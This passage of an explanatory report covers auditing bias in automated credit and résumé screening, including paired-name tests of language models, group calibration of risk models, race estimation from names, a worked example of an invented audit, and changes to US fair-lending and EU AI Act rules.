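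Among real borrowers, the study found an unexplained difference in interest rates of 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. In the paired tests of GPT-4 Turbo, Black applicants' rates were 35 basis points higher when the prompt stated their race and 10 higher when it gave only a name. The two kinds of study are not strictly comparable, but a lender that let this model set its rates would probably have widened racial gaps.

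A gap explained by differences in risk can still come from discrimination. For example, discrimination at work may leave someone unable to pay a bill, which lowers their credit score. The study tests only whether lenders treated applicants differently when their recorded risk was the same.

### How better prediction can widen gaps

In 2022 Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from machine learning, which also widened the differences in interest rates between groups in a simulated market. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study as finding that better prediction could slightly reduce gaps in denials. Gaps in denials can shrink while gaps in interest rates grow, because approval depends only on whether an applicant clears a cutoff, while the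 interest rate also depends on how far the applicant is from it.

A more accurate model can create a gap in predicted risk between Black and white applicants without using race. Suppose a scorecard predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone with a certain credit score, and equal numbers of Black and white applicants have this score. A new model uses more data to divide these applicants into halves with predicted risks of 5% and 15%. If 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants are in the lower-risk half, the average predicted risk is 9% for white applicants and 11% for Black applicants.

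Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the new model's more flexible use of permitted inputs, and little to its ability to reconstruct race from them. If so, removing proxies would do little to narrow the gap.

### Profits on automated personal loans

Repayments can show whether a lender estimates risk equally well for every group, which denial rates and prices do not. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records from an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Its main analysis covers 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. It also uses 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to check one possible explanation for its results.

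The researchers used a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices loans accurately, higher interest should offset higher risk, and loans to each group should be about equally profitable. A group whose loans are unusually profitable is probably paying too much. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, the rate r that solves

amount lent = sum over months t of paymentₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

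and converted it to an annual rate. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than others, and women paid more.

The platform deliberately aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which makes the low returns on loans to Black and male borrowers more surprising, because they were among the riskiest groups. The data also do not support the explanation that these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. The pattern remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the loan first requested.

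Comparing default rates alone would have been less informative. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups will default at different rates even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

The profit test covers only people who received loans, so a lender that rejected qualified Black applicants at random but priced its loans fairly would pass. The platform's results therefore concern pricing and cannot show that its approvals were fair.

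### Calibration by group

The likely cause of the unequal profits is poor calibration. A risk model is calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% default. For a model to be calibrated by group, this has to hold within each group g and at every predicted risk s:

P(default | predicted risk = s, group = g) = s

A model can be right on average and still misprice loans. In an invented example, three groups of equal size all have a predicted default risk of 10%. The loans last one year, and the lender loses everything when a borrower defaults. To break even at that risk, the lender has to charge interest of 0.10 / 0.90, or 11.1%.

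| Group | Predicted risk | Actual default rate | Lender's return at 11.1% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | +2.2% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 12% | −2.2% |

Overall, 10% of borrowers default, which is consistent with the 11.1% price they are charged (0.10 / 0.90), so a check of the whole portfolio finds nothing wrong. But only 8% of group A defaults, so a fair price for its members would be 0.08 / 0.92, or 8.7%, and they overpay by 2.4 percentage points.

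The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for men and for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's actual interest rates fit this pattern, since at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

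The researchers could not identify the reason. Borrowers with the same income and credit history may differ in ways the inputs do not capture, such as whether relatives can help in an emergency. The error need not come from careless modelling or prejudice in the data.

Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected its calibration. With this change, Black borrowers' approval rate would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points, while women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points. Using race or gender in this way is illegal in the United States. Coots and colleagues describe a conflict between two ideas of fairness: ignoring group membership and charging equally risky people the same price.

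A paired-application test would not detect this problem. If the model uses neither names nor group labels, changing the name on an application does not change the price.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, but other American lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it. The platform therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with that of the area where the borrower lives:

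P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.010% of all Black Americans and 0.002% of all white Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

0.5 × 0.010 / (0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 83%

The platform estimated gender in a similar way from first names.

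Random errors in such estimates usually make gaps look smaller, because each estimated group contains members of the other. Suppose loans to Black borrowers return 7% and loans to white borrowers 9%. If 70% of the people labelled Black are Black, and 95% of those labelled white are white, the measured returns are 7.6% and 8.9%. The measured gap is then 1.3 points, while the true gap is 2. Coots and colleagues therefore warn that the disparities on the platform may be larger than they report. Their results were similar when they assigned each person to the most likely group instead of using the probabilities as weights.

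BISG's errors can also follow a pattern. It is likely to misclassify a Black borrower who lives in a mostly white suburb. If such borrowers are richer than the average Black borrower, the people BISG classifies as Black are poorer than Black borrowers as a whole, and the measured gap in approvals may be larger than the true one.

The estimates also make the calibration result harder to interpret. BISG uses addresses, so adding its probabilities to the model also added information about neighbourhoods. Part of the improvement for Black borrowers might reflect where people live rather than their race.

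### Text written by borrowers

Credit models can use what applicants write about their situation. In 2019 Oded Netzer, Alain Lemaire and Michal Herzenstein analysed more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, a website where individuals lend to each other. The wording helped predict default even after they accounted for financial and demographic information. Borrowers who later defaulted were more likely to mention family, God or hardship, and to plead for help.

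These patterns came from task data, the requests and repayment records of Prosper's own borrowers, rather than from a general training corpus, but they could still disadvantage protected groups. A model that lowers the score of anyone who mentions God uses a signal of religion, and American law prohibits credit discrimination on that basis. Even if the word predicts default in the data, it may be a poor reason to reject a particular religious applicant.

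Using a language model to read such requests would add a second possible source of bias, because associations from the model's earlier training could affect how it interprets "single mother" or a sentence in dialect. An auditor could separate the two sources by comparing the language model with a simple word-count model fitted to the same repayment records. If both models had been checked for accuracy and only the language model disadvantaged a group, its earlier training would be a more likely cause.

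Probably few lenders have such systems. None of the banks in the ECB workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and most standard loan applications leave little room for free text.

### The Earnest settlement

A Massachusetts case shows how ordinary inputs and rules can cause disparities without any text data. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), one of Earnest's models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average default rate among a college's borrowers. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms on one product.

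The default rate describes other people who attended the applicant's college. Two applicants with the same income and debts could receive different scores because former students of one applicant's college had repaid less often. The default rate may well help predict repayment, but it can also carry past inequality into new decisions, since a college whose graduates face discrimination at work will tend to have more defaults.

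The allegations also concern other parts of the system. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Earnest used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early in a three-stage process, and one of these rules automatically denied applications based on immigration status. An auditor who tested only the model's scores could miss such a rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. Such training data has the problem of biased labels, which reweighting cannot fix.

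Earnest agreed to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on AI, and to report regularly to the state. No court ruled on the allegations, and the office's announcement does not give the size of the disparities. The case is therefore better evidence of which inputs an auditor should examine than of how much harm those inputs did.

### Regulation B and disparate impact in December 2026

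The Massachusetts case relied partly on disparate impact, which Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, no longer recognises. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Since 1977 it had indicated that the act allowed disparate impact claims, under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since July, removed the effects test and added a statement that the act does not provide for it.

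Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The new official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chose a college variable to exclude Black applicants would break the rule, but a lender that chose it because it predicted default, and never checked its effects, probably would not.

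The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the credit act. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, partly because that law forbids lenders and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that refers to the consequences of their actions. The credit act has no such phrase. The agency also worries that lenders would try to avoid liability by considering race when they design their policies.

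Opponents have a substantial counterargument in the act's history. A 1976 Senate report says that courts may examine the effects of a lender's practices, and it cites the employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB acknowledges this report but considers it insufficient without support in the act's text. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, and many commenters argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt complex AI.

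Two lawsuits are challenging the revised rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, which expects the losing side to appeal. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October. Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

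The Fair Housing Act, which covers home mortgages, and some state laws still allow disparate-impact claims. However, the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Federal Trade Commission, like the CFPB, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

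The value of an auditor's evidence now depends on the type of loan. For a mortgage, a low selection-rate ratio can still be the first step in a federal claim. Regulation B requires evidence of intent for a personal loan, so neither that ratio nor the kind of overpricing that Coots and colleagues found for women is enough on its own. Paired-application tests may become more important, because a system that changes its decision when only the name changes appears to treat people differently by race or sex. But it is unclear whether a court would call the discrimination intentional if the lender did not know that names affected its language model's output.

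## Using the evidence to audit a data pipeline

An auditor can start with the text a system learned from and work towards its decisions, using each measurement to choose the next test. The example here is a résumé screener at a large engineering company, and both the screener and its numbers are invented.

### Listing the components and their data

The auditor first lists every component that reads or writes text, along with the data it learned from.

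| Component | Task | Training corpus | Task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | Extracts job titles, dates and degrees | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Scoring model | Gives each résumé a score | Open | 40,000 past applications, labelled "interviewed" or "not interviewed" |
| Summary writer | Writes three sentences for the recruiter | Undisclosed | None |

The company advances applicants who score above a fixed cutoff, about 28% of the total, and a recruiter then reads their summaries. The list should also include cutoffs, search filters and automatic rejection rules, because these can cause a gap even when no text data is involved. For hosted models, the auditor records the version and the exact prompt, since an update to either can change the results.

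The list already reveals one problem: the label "interviewed" may have taught the scoring model the recruiters' preferences.

### Turning association scores into hypotheses

The scoring model's corpus is open, so the auditor can count words in it. Suppose "mechanical engineer" appears 0.4 times as often near female words as near male ones, "software developer" 0.5 times, "sales manager" 0.6 times and "accountant" 0.95 times. The auditor then hypothesizes that the screener disadvantages women in the first three jobs but not in accounting. Accounting is a control, because gaps in the other three jobs alone could also mean that the screener prefers men for every job.

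The auditor should write down the expected direction of each gap before testing, and also test some jobs and groups for which the scores do not suggest a gap. An auditor could not have predicted from word counts that GritLM would prefer women's names for engineering jobs, or that GPT-3.5 Turbo would mark down Black men but not Black women. Tests for race need one set of names that reflects the applicant pool and another matched for frequency. For a lender, the auditor might write hypotheses about pairs of neighbourhoods with similar incomes and house prices but different racial make-up.

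### When a vendor discloses no corpus

The vendors of the parser and the summary writer disclose nothing about their training text. Word counts from Common Crawl would be a weak substitute, so the auditor can measure the models instead. If a vendor provides word or document vectors, the auditor can run WEAT on them. If the model only returns text, the auditor can have it write many short profiles of people in each occupation and count the pronouns. These measurements describe the finished model, which affects the decision more directly than its corpus does.

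A vendor can disclose useful information without publishing the training corpus. The buyer can ask for the filtering rules, a description of any fine-tuning data, test results for each group and advance notice of updates. Ideally, the contract would require these disclosures and permit the buyer to test the product.

An auditor can test the whole system using only applications and decisions, even if the vendor refuses to share the training corpus. But without the corpus, or a second version of the model trained on different text, the auditor cannot trace a gap between groups to the training text and should report its cause as unknown.

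### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding, g, and the share of discordant pairs, D, in which only one of the two applicants succeeds:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − g²) / g²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. In the callback test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of pairs were discordant. With that share and a gap of 2 percentage points, the calculation is

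n = 7.84 × (0.058 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,130 pairs

Finding a gap of 1 point would take about 4,540 pairs. If 12% of pairs were discordant, finding a 2-point gap would take about 2,340. The auditor does not know the discordant share in advance, so a pilot of a few hundred pairs is worthwhile.

These figures apply to a single comparison. Testing four jobs requires four times as many pairs, and somewhat more after a correction for multiple comparisons. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor makes 1,130 pairs by putting different names on 20 résumés, the test will be less precise than the formula implies.

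In the example, the auditor submits 1,200 pairs for each job. For mechanical engineers, the screener advances 360 applications with men's names and 312 with women's. It advances only the man in 59 pairs and only the woman in 11. The gap is 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 5.3, and McNemar's test rules out chance as a plausible explanation. The selection-rate ratio is 0.87, so the screener would still pass the four-fifths rule.

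Many published audits leave out the interval. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness studies of hiring tools and found no estimate of variability for 75% of the results. This omission can hide a serious risk. Suppose an audit estimates a selection-rate ratio of 0.85. If the standard error is 0.03, there is roughly a 5% chance that the true ratio is below 0.80. If the standard error is 0.10, the chance is about 31%. (Both figures treat the uncertainty as a normal distribution around the estimate.)

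### Swapping components to locate the gap

To find the source of the gap, the auditor changes one component at a time and submits the same 1,200 pairs again. After each change, the auditor resets the cutoff so that the screener still advances 28% of applicants, because a different selection rate could change the gap by itself. These are the invented results for mechanical engineers:

| Version of the screener | Gap (points) |
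|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.0 |
| Name hidden from the parser only | 3.8 |
| Name hidden from the scoring model only | 0.3 |
| Scoring model built on a different pretrained model, same past applications | 3.7 |
| Original pretrained model, reweighted past applications | 1.2 |

Removing the name from the scoring model's input eliminates almost the entire gap, so the parser is not the main problem. Replacing the pretrained model barely changes the gap, but reweighting the past applications reduces it by 2.8 points. The past applications are therefore the more likely source.

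This does not completely rule out the pretraining corpus as a cause, because two pretrained models may have learned the same association from similar web text. The auditor can check by fitting a simple word-count model to the past applications. If that model produces a similar gap, the applications alone are enough to explain it. Steed and colleagues found a comparable result with biographies when they trained a classifier without pretraining.

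The effects of separate swaps may not add up to the whole gap. If the parser and the scoring model both pass on the applicant's sex, hiding it from one may change little because the other still reveals it. The auditor then has to hide it from both at once. The auditor also needs to retrain each version with several random seeds. If the original version's gap ranges from 3.5 to 4.4 points across seeds, random variation alone could explain a difference between 4.0 and 3.7.

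The summary writer needs its own test because it comes after the cutoff. The auditor can generate summaries for pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, then ask recruiters which applicants they would interview without showing them the names.

### Comparing scores and gaps after reweighting

In this invented table, the association score is a job title's average cosine similarity to male terms minus its average cosine similarity to female terms. Reweighting the past applications within each job cannot change the original corpus's score, but fine-tuning on the reweighted data can change the scoring model's vectors, so the auditor measures the association in those vectors.

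| Job | Score before | Score after | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | 0.12 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Sales manager | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Software developer | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Accountant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For mechanical engineers, both the association and the gap fell after reweighting. This is consistent with the association contributing to the gap but does not prove it, because reweighting could have reduced each separately. To test this, the auditor would have to change the association without changing the past applications, then check whether the gap also changed.

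For sales managers, the score fell while the gap remained. The gap must have another source, such as a different component or a feature of names that the score does not measure. The association may also survive in words outside the auditor's lists, as it did in "debiased" word vectors. A company that used the score to decide whether the screener was ready would have approved it for sales jobs even though women were still at a disadvantage.

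For software developers, the gap fell, but the model still associates the job with men. It hardly uses that association when it scores résumés. Several models in the Chilean surname study also had strong associations but made nearly equal decisions. Applicants benefit, but the company should repeat the paired test whenever it changes the model, the input format or the cutoff, because the association could affect decisions again.

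Each gap has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a change of less than about 2 points could be due to chance. Using the same pairs before and after usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Four jobs are far too few to show whether scores predict gaps in general. Even with 30 jobs, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

The auditor should also check how reweighting changed the error rates for men and women. The labels in the example record interviews, so this check needs a better measure of qualification.

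### Monitoring real applicants

Suppose the company adopts the reweighted version. Over the next year, 3,600 men and 1,200 women apply for mechanical engineering jobs. The screener advances 1,080 of the men (30%) and 276 of the women (23%), a ratio of 0.77. The 7-point gap (95% interval about 4 to 10) is clearly larger than the 1.2-point gap in the paired test.

Names therefore explain only a small part of the difference. Men and women may have different qualifications, or the screener may respond to proxies such as hobbies, colleges and career breaks. The company can begin by comparing men and women with similar experience and degrees, then mask suspected proxies one at a time.

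The company should calculate the ratio separately for each job and at the cutoff it uses, although Local Law 144 lets auditors of scoring tools use the median score instead. It should also record how often recruiters overrule the screener for each group. Because the company learns how well people perform only if it hires them, it should interview a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff to check whether the screener is rejecting good candidates.

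### Résumés that reflect the population

A new kind of test tries to separate the effects of qualifications and proxies before a screener goes into use. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population data. Education, experience, names and home states differ between groups roughly as they do among real workers. Language models scored each résumé from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided the difference between groups into three parts:

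total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

One study counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. In a hypothetical case, men might gain 1.5 points through qualifications and 0.5 through proxies but lose 2 points through a direct effect. These effects would add up to zero, so a comparison of average scores would find no difference between men and women. The study found direct and indirect effects that cancelled out in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected characteristic. Both qualifications and proxies had significant effects in 53 of the 120 combinations.

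The direct effects are hard to interpret. They were significant in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not show the applicant's sex or race. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred them from other details and used them. But a model can infer sex only from something in the résumé, such as the name, which the researchers count as a proxy. They merged categories of some variables to make the estimates more stable, so part of the effect of names may have been counted in the direct effect.

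They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true amount of bias in the models they tested, and suggest building models with a known bias to check whether the method recovers it. Until someone does this, auditors can use the method to find gaps that cancel out but should not rely on the exact size of each part. The calculation also cannot determine whether an employer may lawfully use a particular qualification.

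### Testing whether a screener ranks by qualification

A screener that picks applicants at random would pass a paired-application test, because on average it treats every group equally. An auditor therefore also needs to know whether the screener favors better-qualified candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that requires neither the vendor's training data nor hiring records.

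Language models extracted the required and preferred qualifications from 186 job descriptions and wrote résumés that met exactly the requirements. Removing one to three required qualifications made a candidate weaker, and adding one to three preferred ones made a candidate stronger. A good screener should choose the stronger candidate every time. The table shows how often four of the nine models tested did so, with ranges reflecting résumés written by two different models.

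| Model | One qualification differs | Three qualifications differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

In most of the errors, the model did not choose, which the test allowed. A screener that has to rank everyone cannot abstain, so these figures do not show how often it would put the weaker candidate first. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

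The researchers also forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates from different groups. The models selected white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps, so a model can be good at recognising qualifications and still favour one group when candidates are equal.

The test measures whether a screener follows the job description, not whether the people it selects perform well at work. A requirement that has little to do with the job would count as much as any other. Scores were about 0.09 lower on average with anonymised real résumés from Reddit, so auditors should treat results from synthetic résumés as optimistic. Still, an employer can easily repeat the test on its own vacancies, and a screener that fails it is hard to justify even if its selection rates are equal.

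### White-box sensitivity tests

A white-box test changes a model's internal state instead of its input. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose an audit procedure based on activation steering, the technique that Tripathy and Buckmann used on Gemma 3. They derive a gender vector v from sentences with varying degrees of gendered language. While the model processes an application, they remove the gender signal already present in its hidden state h and add a controlled amount:

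new h = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, ρ is the strength of the existing signal, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The sensitivity score is the slope of the model's output as λ increases. The researchers scaled v so that the range of λ matches the gender signals in a set of sentences that ChatGPT wrote. This partly answers the objection to Tripathy and Buckmann's test, which added a vector far larger than any change of name would produce.

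They applied the method to 1,000 German loan applicants, whom four models classified as good or bad credit risks. The table compares the method's results with those of two ordinary tests. Negative numbers mean the model was less likely to classify women as bad risks.

| Model | Changing the stated gender (points) | Changing the name (points) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
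| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender made almost no difference, but steering and changing the name both revealed a disadvantage for men. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering reflects real risks that a simple input test misses. But the table uses only extreme names, which parents give almost exclusively to one sex. When the researchers included all names with at least 90% of bearers of one sex, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. The extreme names may also differ from others in how common they are or which ethnic group they suggest. The steering score is a change per unit of λ, so its size cannot be compared directly with a gap between two groups.

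For race, the method is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical criminal trial, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a vector based on African American dialect raised its conviction rate, while describing the speaker as Black instead of white lowered it by 14.4 points. The researchers see such contradictions as a weakness of input tests. Another explanation is that the model responds differently to dialect than to racial labels. Auditors should focus most on the signals that appear in real applications.

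A high steering score is a good reason to try more names and proxies in a paired test, but it does not prove that applicants receive unequal treatment. Most buyers would need the vendor to run the test.

### Retraining with altered labels

An auditor who suspects that past decisions were biased can change some of the labels that record them, retrain the model and see which applicants get a different result. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) looked for the smallest set of label changes that would alter a given person's result. Their method ranks past cases by how much their labels are likely to affect that result. It then flips the labels at the top of the ranking and retrains the model, stopping when the result changes or it reaches a limit.

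For 38 of the 182 people tested in a dataset of German borrowers, changing a single label reversed the model's prediction. On four larger datasets, the method reversed the prediction for 9% to 22% of people by changing at most 0.1% of the labels. The true shares may be higher, since the method did not try every combination of labels.

A reversal shows that a person's result depends on a few past decisions, but not that those decisions were wrong. An auditor can read the files behind them and look for signs of unfair treatment. Retraining the model on the original labels with different random seeds is also useful, because a borderline result may change even when the labels stay the same.

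The experiments used small neural networks trained on tabular data, and retraining one took about a second or less. The method could suit a lender with a similar model. Fine-tuning a language model hundreds of times would take far more computation, and nobody has shown that the ranking works for one.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make part of this procedure a legal duty. It classifies software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk in most cases. Article 10 applies to the system's provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The provider must examine the training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent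 and mitigate them.

Article 10 does not prescribe an association score, a selection-rate ratio or a threshold. A provider might therefore just count the men and women in its task data, but a classifier's errors can differ greatly between the two groups even when the counts are balanced. Comparing the system's decisions before and after changing the data would be much better evidence that the provider had found the biases that matter.

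These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the new requirements take effect do not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. This exemption covers a screener launched in November 2027. Replacing the language model inside the screener might count as a significant change, but the regulation does not mention that case.

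### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To calculate selection rates by race, an auditor needs to know applicants' race, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of personal data. Sex is not in a special category, so gender audits face fewer restrictions. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies but creates no new duty to look for bias.

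The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively.
- The company must limit re-use of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the company must document it.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
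- Its records must explain why it needed the data.

Because paired-application tests use synthetic applicants, a company may have to explain why these tests are not enough. One good reason is that they cannot show how proxies affect the real applicant pool. The ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to send the data to an outside auditor, who may have to supply code for the company to run. The deletion rule could also hinder long-term monitoring, since a company that deletes applicants' race after fixing a gap cannot use the same records to check whether the gap returns.

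### How far the duties reach a general model's corpus

It is unclear whether Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a résumé screener to examine the text used to train the general language model inside it. The act defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters" (Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the parameters in such a screener were fitted to web text, so a literal reading would include that text.

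But the act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A company that builds a screener on someone else's model usually cannot see the text that model was trained on, and Article 10's data requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, which did not exist when the developer collected that text. A narrower reading that covers only the screener's own task data and test data therefore seems more workable. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data, and a company that only writes a prompt for an existing model might argue that its system qualifies.

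The rules for general-purpose models only partly fill the gap. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they curated it. Their technical documentation, which regulators can request, must also describe methods for detecting identifiable biases where applicable. None of these rules explicitly requires developers to measure gender or racial associations in the corpus. Article 4a would allow them to use sensitive data for such a study, but the study would be voluntary.

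The act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 10, and these could settle the question. Until then, a provider that cannot inspect the corpus can test the finished system for the biases that Article 10 describes. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screener may have to run these tests itself, because an employer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can become its provider under the act.
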